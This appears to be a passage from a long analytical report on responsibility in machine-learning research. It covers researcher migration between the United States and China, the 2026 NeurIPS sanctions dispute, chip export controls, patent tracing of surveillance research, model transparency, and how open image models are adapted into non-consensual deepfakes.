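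Trends are even less reliable. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, the same year that the unknown share jumped, and Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in the database's coverage. The American share of citations hardly changed. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be American papers whose authors' institutions were not recorded. The database is also biased in the other direction, since it covers only English-language papers and so omits whatever Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

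### Where researchers train and work

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, traced 10,280 researchers, about 40% of everyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the study, 41% of these researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States had 46% and China had 27%.

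China did this mostly by keeping its own graduates. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that about 97% of the sampled researchers working in China had earned their first degree there, compared with 34% of those working in the United States. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years. But the study includes only authors who kept a structured online profile up to date, so its results would be misleading if Chinese authors had become more diligent about this than others. The Economist similarly found that half of the presenting researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

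The United States is still the main destination for researchers who go abroad, though fewer are arriving. Stanford HAI measures arrivals minus departures, and the American figure fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, on a twelve-month rolling average. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at about 17. These data leave out researchers in China, so they can't show how many Chinese researchers went home.

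The United States and China have both made it harder for researchers to move between countries. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to the Chinese military. China can bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break its export controls in a way that threatens its technological security.

National labels still obscure how many researchers train in one country and work in another. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent, and InfoCom reports that the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States has since risen by four percentage points. A model labeled American may therefore owe a lot to researchers educated in China.

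However, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Researchers learn one another's standards partly by writing papers together, so norms adopted in one country now have fewer ways to spread to the other.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

NeurIPS is one of the few places where researchers from China and the United States still meet in large numbers. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. The dispute of March 2026, in which the organisers backed down over a rule on sanctioned institutions, therefore also tested who has power over an international conference.

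Before 2026, NeurIPS turned away only people and organisations on the United States Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. Baptista notes that the Treasury often uses this list against militants and drug traffickers. American law forbids providing services to anyone on it, and NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing as services.

The handbook of 23 March also referred to SDNs, but it linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) that covers the SDN list and other sanctions lists that NeurIPS had no duty to apply. Anyone who looked up Chinese companies such as the telecoms group Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, or the chipmaker SMIC would have concluded that NeurIPS now barred them.

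On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call on 26 March and also planned to delist NeurIPS. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected the same day. NeurIPS's first response, posted on social media, was vague.

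On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative work in its evaluations. Later that day the NeurIPS organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and went back to using only the SDN list.

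CAST may not have caused the reversal, despite the timing. NeurIPS had begun to respond the day before, researchers outside China were also refusing to review, and the Computer Federation's threat had been public for two days. The organisers could also drop the broader rule easily, since the law had never required it. They kept the part that the law does require, and NeurIPS still rejects submissions from anyone on the SDN list, which by Global Times's count includes 873 Chinese entities. A longer boycott could not have changed that unless the foundation that runs NeurIPS had moved abroad, which some researchers suggested.

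The Wire China reported in April that CAST was still refusing to recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. He also said that national scientific bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

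It is unclear how many researchers stayed away. Total submissions to NeurIPS still rose steeply in 2026, so there was no general collapse, but no breakdown by country is public yet. The organising committee listed by NeurIPS (2026) still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

*IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that Chinese researchers submitted no fewer papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2026, even though the China Computer Federation had downgraded the conference in its rankings. Visa problems kept many of them from attending. A lower ranking is a milder penalty than CAST's, so NeurIPS may have lost more Chinese submissions.

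### The power of conferences and national societies

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook allows organisers to revoke a paper's published status, report an author to their employer and pass names to other conferences. These penalties would worry a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but would matter much less to a company that is happy to sell a model without publishing anything about it.

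The dispute also showed that a conference doesn't control what its approval is worth. In China, CAST's evaluations affect tenure and grants, so CAST can make a NeurIPS paper less valuable to a Chinese author even though it has no say in how NeurIPS chooses papers.

National societies such as CAST are much closer to being organised groups in French's sense than the field as a whole is. They have decision procedures and penalties, and four of them acted within three days. In principle they could use the same powers for safety, for example by refusing to count papers that release working tools for attacking computer systems. But they have power only over people who need their money or recognition, and an engineer at a Chinese AI company such as DeepSeek may need neither.

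### Chips as a control point

If conferences and societies can't bind the whole field, governments or suppliers might. Suppose researchers everywhere agreed that nobody should build AI systems to break into power stations, and two groups decided to build one anyway. A company wants to train a huge model and needs 100,000 new chips, while a university group in Brazil wants to fine-tune a small downloaded model on a few dozen chips it bought years ago.

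Cutting off advanced chips looks like the best way to stop the company. Stanford HAI reports that a single manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia and AMD. Competitors would need decades of expertise, specialised equipment and a great deal of money to replace it. Machine-learning researchers have no say over this supply, which TSMC's managers control, subject to Taiwanese law and, for TSMC's US operations, American law.

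TSMC could have a large effect quickly. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at any moment is less than a year old. Without new chips, growth would nearly stop. But the existing capacity, equal to about 17 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, would remain, and a company that owned enough of it could move it from other work to the forbidden model.

TSMC would also have trouble refusing to supply chips for one particular purpose. It sells to chip designers, whose customers may rent out computing time, and the same chip can train a hacking model or a medical one. To stop the company in this example, someone further along the supply chain would have to find out what the chips were for.

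The Brazilian group would escape altogether because it needs no new chips, and its model might not be much worse. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

### Export controls on chips

The United States government already uses chips as a control point by restricting which ones companies may sell to China. It has put hundreds of Chinese companies and universities on lists that stop them from legally acquiring a wide range of advanced American technology, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). American officials decide who goes on these lists, and the rules apply well beyond American territory because many products depend on American technology.

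These controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Stanford HAI finds that American models are trained with more computing power than Chinese ones, though it can't fully confirm this for recent years because American companies no longer publish the figures. China still produced 30 notable models in 2025. Chinese companies are also building substitutes. Huawei has a small but growing share of the world's AI computing capacity, and InfoCom reports that Alibaba has presented a chip it calls the most powerful in China.

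A more basic problem with using export controls to enforce a norm for the whole field is that they discriminate by country rather than by conduct. If the company building the power-station model were American, it could buy as many chips as it could afford, while a Chinese hospital on one of the lists could not buy them to detect tumours. Chinese researchers therefore have good reason to see the controls as a way to keep them behind, and may suspect the same motive in any later proposal for joint restraint.

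### National law

A government can forbid the work itself, regardless of which chips it runs on. Of these control points, only such a ban could stop the Brazilian group, but only Brazil's authorities could readily impose it.

A country's laws sometimes have effects abroad. NeurIPS must apply American sanctions at its main 2026 meeting in Sydney because its foundation is in California. Governments can also restrict individuals directly. China reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a start-up founded in China, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta.

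Legal control over research has also loosened at times. The Transmitter recounts that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. Journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could then continue editing work from countries such as Iran and Cuba. Researchers' access to a journal or conference can therefore depend on how one office interprets a law, and a field that relied on such an office to enforce its norms would also depend on that office's future decisions.

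### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China together account for up to 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and about three quarters of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie sample work in one of the two countries. A rule that both governments agreed on and enforced would cover most of the work at the frontier, but much less of the research literature, because the two countries together account for about 41% of publications with a known country.

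American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

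Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks should help the United States and China prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

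No research has to pass through the dialogue, so it is not yet a control point. None of the reported terms would stop the company from training its model, and Brazil isn't a party. The incident channel could still help each side see what goes wrong on the other. Its value depends on each government choosing to report its own failures, and a government may be least willing to do that when the failure involves a military system or a leading national company.

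### Whether outsiders can carry on

If American researchers alone gave up a line of work, Chinese researchers could continue nearly all of it. They have the people, write a large share of the best papers, and have a growing supply of Chinese-made chips. American researchers could likewise continue nearly all of the work if only Chinese researchers gave it up, and they would have more computing power than their Chinese counterparts.

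If the United States and China both stopped frontier work, it would be much harder to replace. South Korea and Europe together produced seven notable models in 2025, and developers there would still need chips from TSMC, which the United States and China could press not to supply them. Outsiders might eventually catch up, but it would take years and a lot of money. That delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make the work safer.

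People in dozens of countries can do research that needs few chips, and they can download many of the models they need, so no agreement now under discussion would stop them all. Some might still choose to hold back because they shared the worry.

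## Tracing research papers into commercial products

Counts of machine learning researchers show who they are and where they work, but not how their papers are used. Companies rarely list the research behind a product. Patents are a partial substitute, because US applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, including academic papers, and these disclosures are public.

### How a tracing study works

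To trace papers into products, researchers choose a set of papers, search for patents that cite them and classify what those patents are for. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) selected 1,747 papers on "responsible AI", which covers topics such as fairness and privacy, from about 175,000 and searched 15 million American patents for citations to them. Inventors cite papers in no standard format, so the team used software to extract the title from each citation, find near matches and compare the authors' names.

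Patents cited 97 of the 1,747 papers, or about 5.6%. The share ranged from 2.8% for papers on accountability to 7.8% for papers on sustainability. About half of the papers had a public code repository, usually within a year.

Research takes much longer to reach patents. Septiandri and colleagues report an average delay of more than eight years, but their papers date from 2015 to 2022 and their patents end in 2022, so that figure must be an extrapolation. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) measures back from patents to the human-computer interaction papers they cite and finds an average delay of 10.5 years.

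Inventors seem to notice one another's patents sooner. Stanford HAI reports that most AI patents are first cited by a later patent within two to three years. It also reports that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32% to 44% of those from elsewhere. The delays aren't strictly comparable, since a first citation comes earlier than an average one. Even so, patents give poor early warning, and we can learn little from a tracing study finished in 2026 about the uses of a paper from 2023.

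### Computer vision and surveillance

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues applied the method to computer vision, the part of machine learning that interprets images. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from one long-running conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the press release for their 2025 article in *Nature*.

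The team read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents and recorded what kind of data each one extracted. According to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which describes an earlier preprint, a computer program scanned the rest for surveillance words from a list the team had drawn up.

In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. ScienceBlog's *Computer Vision Research Fuels Mass Surveillance Machine* reports that 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents explicitly extracted data about bodies or body parts, and that another 18% of the papers dealt with spaces such as homes, offices and streets. The automated scan found five times as many papers with downstream surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

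A sample of 100 papers is large enough to support the main finding, since the true share would be between about 83% and 94%, allowing only for sampling error. The definition matters more, because the study counted any extraction of human data. A system that helps a car brake for pedestrians therefore falls in the same category as one that helps police follow a protester. Luca Soldaini, a co-author, told 404 Media that such cars still record people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. That is a fair reason to worry about the cars, but it doesn't show that the researchers behind the braking systems were working on surveillance.

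CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower category, "visual surveillance research", for algorithms such as facial recognition that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It cautions that only a small segment of computer vision may be relevant to any particular concern. The share of the field devoted to building tools for watching people is therefore probably below 90%.

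The fivefold rise is also in the number of papers behind surveillance patents, not their share of all computer vision papers. That number would have risen even if researchers' interests had stayed the same, because the field grew enormously over those decades. However, the recent total is too low because papers from the late 2010s had had little time to collect patent citations.

The work came from both companies and universities. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft as the largest source of surveillance research, followed by Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Birhane suggested that researchers could refuse, as conscientious objectors, to work on such projects, or protest together to get them cancelled.

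### Why a citation doesn't prove a cause

A patent's citation of a research paper does not prove that the product depended on that paper. For example, a shop might install cameras that follow each customer from shelf to shelf, and the patent behind them might cite a 2012 university paper on detecting people in crowds. The engineers may have built their system from that paper, but a patent lawyer may have found it after they had finished, or the patent may mention it only as a method that was too slow. Even if the engineers did use it, they might have managed equally well with one of a dozen similar papers.

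Some patents almost certainly cite papers only as background. One of the sustainability papers that Septiandri and colleagues found cited in patents is a 2019 paper warning about how much energy language models consume. An inventor might cite it to explain why a more efficient method is needed. Septiandri and colleagues tried to classify why patents cite papers but gave up because the results were unreliable.

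Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, studied papers that cite patents rather than patents that cite papers. Of 189,073 AI-related articles in a biomedical archive, only 746 cited patents. Li and Bu used three language models to classify 1,544 of these citations by purpose. Background citations were mostly neutral and appeared in introductions, while citations to patented technology that a paper had adopted appeared more often in the methods. They conclude that a citation is not a direct sign that knowledge has passed from one document to the other. Patents citing papers could follow a different pattern, but the same distinction between background and use applies.

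Patents are also an imperfect record of which research reaches products. Many patents never become products, and companies keep some of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. Research can affect products through regulation too. Septiandri and colleagues point out that the draft of the European Union's AI Act referred to model cards, a standard way of documenting models that researchers had proposed in 2019.

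These problems make it risky to blame researchers because a surveillance patent cites their paper, but they matter less for the overall pattern. If loose citations are about as common in surveillance patents as in other patents, excluding them would have little effect on the proportions that Kalluri and colleagues found.

### What authors say their work is for

Papers also record what their authors thought was worth mentioning. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The papers dated from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and the team coded more than 3,500 sentences by hand (Birhane, *Automating Ambiguity*, thesis, 2022). Two people coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the categories were usable but left room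 for judgement.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts*, 71% did not mention any societal need or effect. One paper discussed negative impacts, another mentioned the possibility, and the other 98 did neither.

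These figures describe the field before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors for broader impact statements. We can't infer from them what the authors privately thought, since a short conference paper has room for little beyond its results. But reviewers accepted these papers and colleagues cited them heavily, so the field clearly didn't expect its best work to discuss harm. Birhane and Kalluri also led the surveillance study, so it would be useful for another group to repeat both studies.

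Authors sometimes mention society, usually to promise a benefit. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) calls such promises "social claims" and argues that nobody is accountable for them. For example, medical researchers may claim that their model will improve care when their only evidence is a score on a standard dataset. If patients see no improvement, the researchers face no consequences, and later papers can cite the claim as if it were established.

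Kou and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. A 2014 paper described its system as closely approaching human performance, and another called the technology convenient for a wide range of uses. Police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error. Kou and colleagues leave tracing causal links to future work, and this case shows why that work is needed, because police had to buy a system and trust its match before they arrested anyone, and there is no evidence that either paper influenced them.

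Porter and colleagues' test for assigning roles requires a duty to be clear and within the person's ability. A duty to support the claims you choose to make, or else delete them, easily passes this test, but a duty to predict every effect of a method does not. This distinction helps address the objection that predicting social effects isn't part of machine-learning researchers' role because they have no training in social questions.

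### Whether general methods have foreseeable uses

Many researchers would reply that their methods are too general to have foreseeable uses. NeurIPS partly accepts this in its checklist guidance. It expects many papers to be foundational and asks authors to point out negative applications only if there is a direct path to them. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces this guidance and answers that the question doesn't apply. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper on why neural networks work on new data, gives a fuller answer. It reports no known direct path from its result to a specific effect on society, beyond the general effects of progress in learning theory.

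The reply is convincing for that paper, because a better theory of learning might help a hospital or a spy agency, and the researchers cannot tell which.

But the uses of a theoretical paper are sometimes foreseeable. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) is also largely mathematical, yet it warns that someone could cite its bounds to certify a type of model as reliable for important decisions without testing it on the task. This risk could be foreseen without predicting a particular product, by asking how a reader might misuse the result.

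The reply that researchers can't foresee how their work will be used is weakest when the method is designed for people. An author who improves the tracking of pedestrians across several cameras doesn't know who will buy the system, but can hardly be surprised if a buyer uses it to track them. Calling people "objects" makes such work look more general than it is. ScienceBlog quotes a paper that uses "moving object" for vehicles, animals and people alike.

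A field can also foresee how its work will be used more easily than one author can. Most papers never appear in a patent, so an individual author can reasonably expect that theirs won't be commercialized. The field can be nearly certain that companies will apply some of its research on detecting people to surveillance, because they have done so for decades. This supports a forward-looking duty for the field, or at least for its conferences and funders, even where no single author deserves blame. The claim that harm was unforeseeable is also weaker for authors who promise benefits. If they can foresee better medical care, they should be able to foresee some of the ways it could go wrong.

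### Products presented as research

Companies also present products as research. When a frontier laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. System cards have tables and references like scientific papers, and some contain more safety testing than a conference paper would. But the company chooses what to include, and no independent reviewer can reject the report or delay the product.

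OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's scores on many tests but withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Without these details, other scientists could not repeat the work or tell which of the company's choices had produced the results.

Companies have also become slower to publish their methods. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers for general use now.

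Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as were released without it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. These averages aren't directly comparable, because for 2025 the team rewrote many of the criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which scored below the 2024 average. The team also had to gather the information itself for six companies in 2025, whereas every company scored in 2024 had submitted its own report.

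Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies' scores fell between those years, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), although the new criteria affect these comparisons too. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies generally scored higher.

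A company would be right, for example, to withhold the training code for a model that was good at designing pathogens, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from withholding code to protect profits. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorised answers.

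### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer shows how work can move from science to a consumer product with neither scientific nor commercial norms covering every step. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation, where it beat the previous best systems, and said they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. OpenAI then used the design for its GPT models and, in 2022, for ChatGPT.

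| Step | Norms of science | Norms of product safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: the transformer paper | Peer review at NeurIPS, a standard translation test, public code | None, as the paper was not a product |
| 2018: OpenAI's first GPT model | Public report, code and model, but no conference review | None |
| 2020: GPT-3 | Peer review at NeurIPS; the paper discusses misuse and bias | OpenAI controls access and sets rules for customers |
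| November 2022: ChatGPT | A blog post without a research paper | OpenAI's own tests and filters |
| March 2023: GPT-4, sold through ChatGPT | A technical report without the model's size, data or method | Tests by OpenAI and experts it invited; the Italian privacy regulator orders a temporary halt to ChatGPT |

"Attention Is All You Need" has an unusually clear causal link to ChatGPT, since it introduced the transformer, the T in GPT. But someone tracing patents could easily miss the link, because although Google patented the design, the connection to ChatGPT is through OpenAI's papers and engineers.

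In 2017, the NeurIPS reviewers of "Attention Is All You Need" had to judge whether its design, the Transformer, translated text well, and it did. They had no reason to ask whether a chatbot built on it might give a teenager dangerous advice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it tested for such risks itself, and no outside body had to approve the product before the public could use it. OpenAI called the launch a "research preview", a label that signalled mistakes were likely but also made a product used by millions sound like an experiment. The Italian data protection regulator acted four months later, over personal data and the lack of age checks, and had no role in judging the science.

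"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) contributed a great deal to ChatGPT, but the researchers who wrote it deserve little blame for the product's faults. They could foresee that their method would be widely used, but not that it would lead to this product. OpenAI knew what it was releasing and could have waited. It had the most control and knowledge, but by the time of the release, scientific review had largely stopped and outside safety review had hardly begun.

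### Whether others can see a breach

Suppose machine-learning researchers agreed not to build systems that identify people by the way they walk. A university group that broke the rule would probably publish its work, because its members need papers for their careers. Other researchers could read the paper and object, although a search for suspicious words might miss it if it referred to people as "objects".

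A company could break the same rule without publishing anything. Any patent application it filed would usually stay secret for 18 months. Outsiders could test the product once it was on sale, but they would struggle to find out what data the company had used or whether it had built the forbidden feature for one private customer.

Members of the field could therefore fairly easily check a rule about what authors may claim or publish, because papers are public. A rule about what companies may train would be harder to check, because that would depend on employees willing to report violations or on inspectors with access to company records.

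## Tracing harm from models whose weights anyone can download

A developer that lets people download its model can no longer switch it off or close a user's account, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Other people can alter the model and pass it on, so tracing a harm to its source means following the model through each person who changed or shared it.

### What a developer releases

A model's weights are a long list of numbers that determine its output for a given input. A developer releases them by putting the files on a website, usually with a licence and a short program for running the model. Developers often keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

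Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, even to stop it refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer is unlikely to find out what people do on their own computers, so its last real chance to prevent those uses is before release.

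### Who releases models and who downloads them

Among the 95 notable models of 2025, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release after API access, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Fewer than half of the models were therefore released this way. Other developers released weights with conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. These proportions may have changed, because Stanford HAI has since raised its count for 2025 to 59 American and 35 Chinese notable models.

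Most open models are too obscure to appear in that count. People share them on Hugging Face, the main website for open models, where uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found from the site's internal logs that company models fell from 69.2% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. Models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals rose from 16.5% to 38.7% over the same period.

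Many hobbyists adapt models that companies have already trained. They probably aren't training large models from scratch, which few could afford. Longpre and colleagues also describe new intermediaries who compress or repackage other people's models so that ordinary computers can run them. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

The download logs are imperfect evidence of who uses which models. Some software repeatedly downloads the same old model without anyone using it, so the team counted one download per user per day and, for trends in popularity, ignored models more than a year old. One download can also serve a whole company, and nobody logs the copies that people pass on afterwards. The team examined in detail only each week's 200 most-downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads, so a model made to depict one private person would hardly ever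 appear. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which explains their unusual access but also gives them a stake in the subject.

It has also become harder to trace a model back to its training data. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed the training data and made it available. By 2025, the share had fallen to about 40%.

### How far open models trail closed ones

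A frontier laboratory's refusal to sell a dangerous ability matters only until somebody releases an open model that has it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

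The answer also depends on which open model one picks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train towards. It concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the post acknowledges that outside companies may run the open models badly during private tests, which would exaggerate the gap.

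Someone who downloads a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. A university group with a few dozen old chips would therefore be much more than four months behind.

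### From a base model to a sexual deepfake

Image generators need far less hardware, and people have used open ones to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied the models behind such pictures. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader and found 34,439. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

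Most of these are variants made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to online guides, this can take as few as 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With the add-on, the base model can depict one person's face and body in any scene it is able to draw.

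The team also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular base models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for making deepfakes.

These numbers measure how easy the tools are to get, not how many sexual images people made with them. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Only about one in eight of the deepfake variants advertised sexual content in its name, usually by naming a performer in adult films. That probably understates how many were meant for sexual content, since the sites' rules give uploaders a reason to be discreet, and the study missed everything people share privately. During the research, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind,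 whose parent company sells closed image generators.

Suppose a man takes twenty photographs from the Instagram account of a fitness instructor with 8,000 followers, trains an add-on and uploads it under her name. A stranger downloads it and makes sexual images of her. (Hawkins and colleagues found a "celebrity" variant of someone with fewer than 10,000 followers, so the case is realistic.) At least six parties contributed:

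| Party | What they knew | What they could have done | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | That people misuse open image models, but not whom they would target | Removed sexual images from the training data, or kept the weights private | Reputation and customers |
| Compilers of the base model's dataset | That images scraped from the web include pornography | Filtered the collection | Citations, or a better product |
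| Maker of the add-on | Whom it depicted, and that she hadn't agreed | Not made it | Attention, and perhaps tips |
| Developers of the interface, the program that runs the model | That some users make sexual deepfakes | Refused to help them, or added blocks that users could remove | Users and contributors |
| Hosting site | The names and tags on its own pages | Deleted the add-on and banned its maker | Traffic and sales |
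| User | What the images were and whom they showed | Not made them | The images |

The user and the maker of the add-on deserve the most blame, because each knew who the victim was and could have stopped. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive for makers, since Civitai's users had tipped them about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model. One person had uploaded 975 of the models, which a host could remove by banning a single account.

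Hosts are best placed to prevent this kind of harm at scale. At the time of the study, Hugging Face's rules forbade content that depicts people without their consent, but the site still hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants. Civitai banned sexual portrayals of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban the models that produce them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing non-sexual sample images.

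Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to depict minors photorealistically. That suggests it could have enforced a similar rule for adults. In May 2025, after the period the study covers, 404 Media reported that Civitai had banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. The companies had not helped build any of the models, but Civitai could not easily do business without them.

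Responsibility is harder to assign to the developer of the base model. Nobody at Black Forest Labs, which made Flux, could have known about the fitness instructor. But the company could foresee the general pattern, because people had been sharing celebrity models on Civitai for almost two years before it released Flux. Removing sexual images from the training data would have helped somewhat, although other people could restore the ability to generate them by fine-tuning. Keeping the weights private would have stopped people from making add-ons for Flux, but it would also have prevented every legitimate use that depends on having the weights. Whether the company should have kept them private depends on how much harm Flux added to what Stable Diffusion already allowed.

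### What developers say about their part

Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022). The contributors believed people should be free to run software for any purpose, and many saw the technology as neutral and its arrival as inevitable. These beliefs limited what they thought they could do about misuse.

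Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by how a system is built and harm caused by how people use it. Openness helps with the first kind, because outsiders can inspect the code and report, for example, that a program works badly on dark skin. It does little about the second, because reviewers will find no fault in a deepfake program that works perfectly, and volunteers who improve it also make abuse easier. The interviews show that developers can hold these views sincerely, but they cover only one project, so they can't show how common the views are.

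### Why responsibility gets lost along the chain

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out that each organisation in a chain like this can usually see only its immediate suppliers and customers. They call this limit the "accountability horizon".

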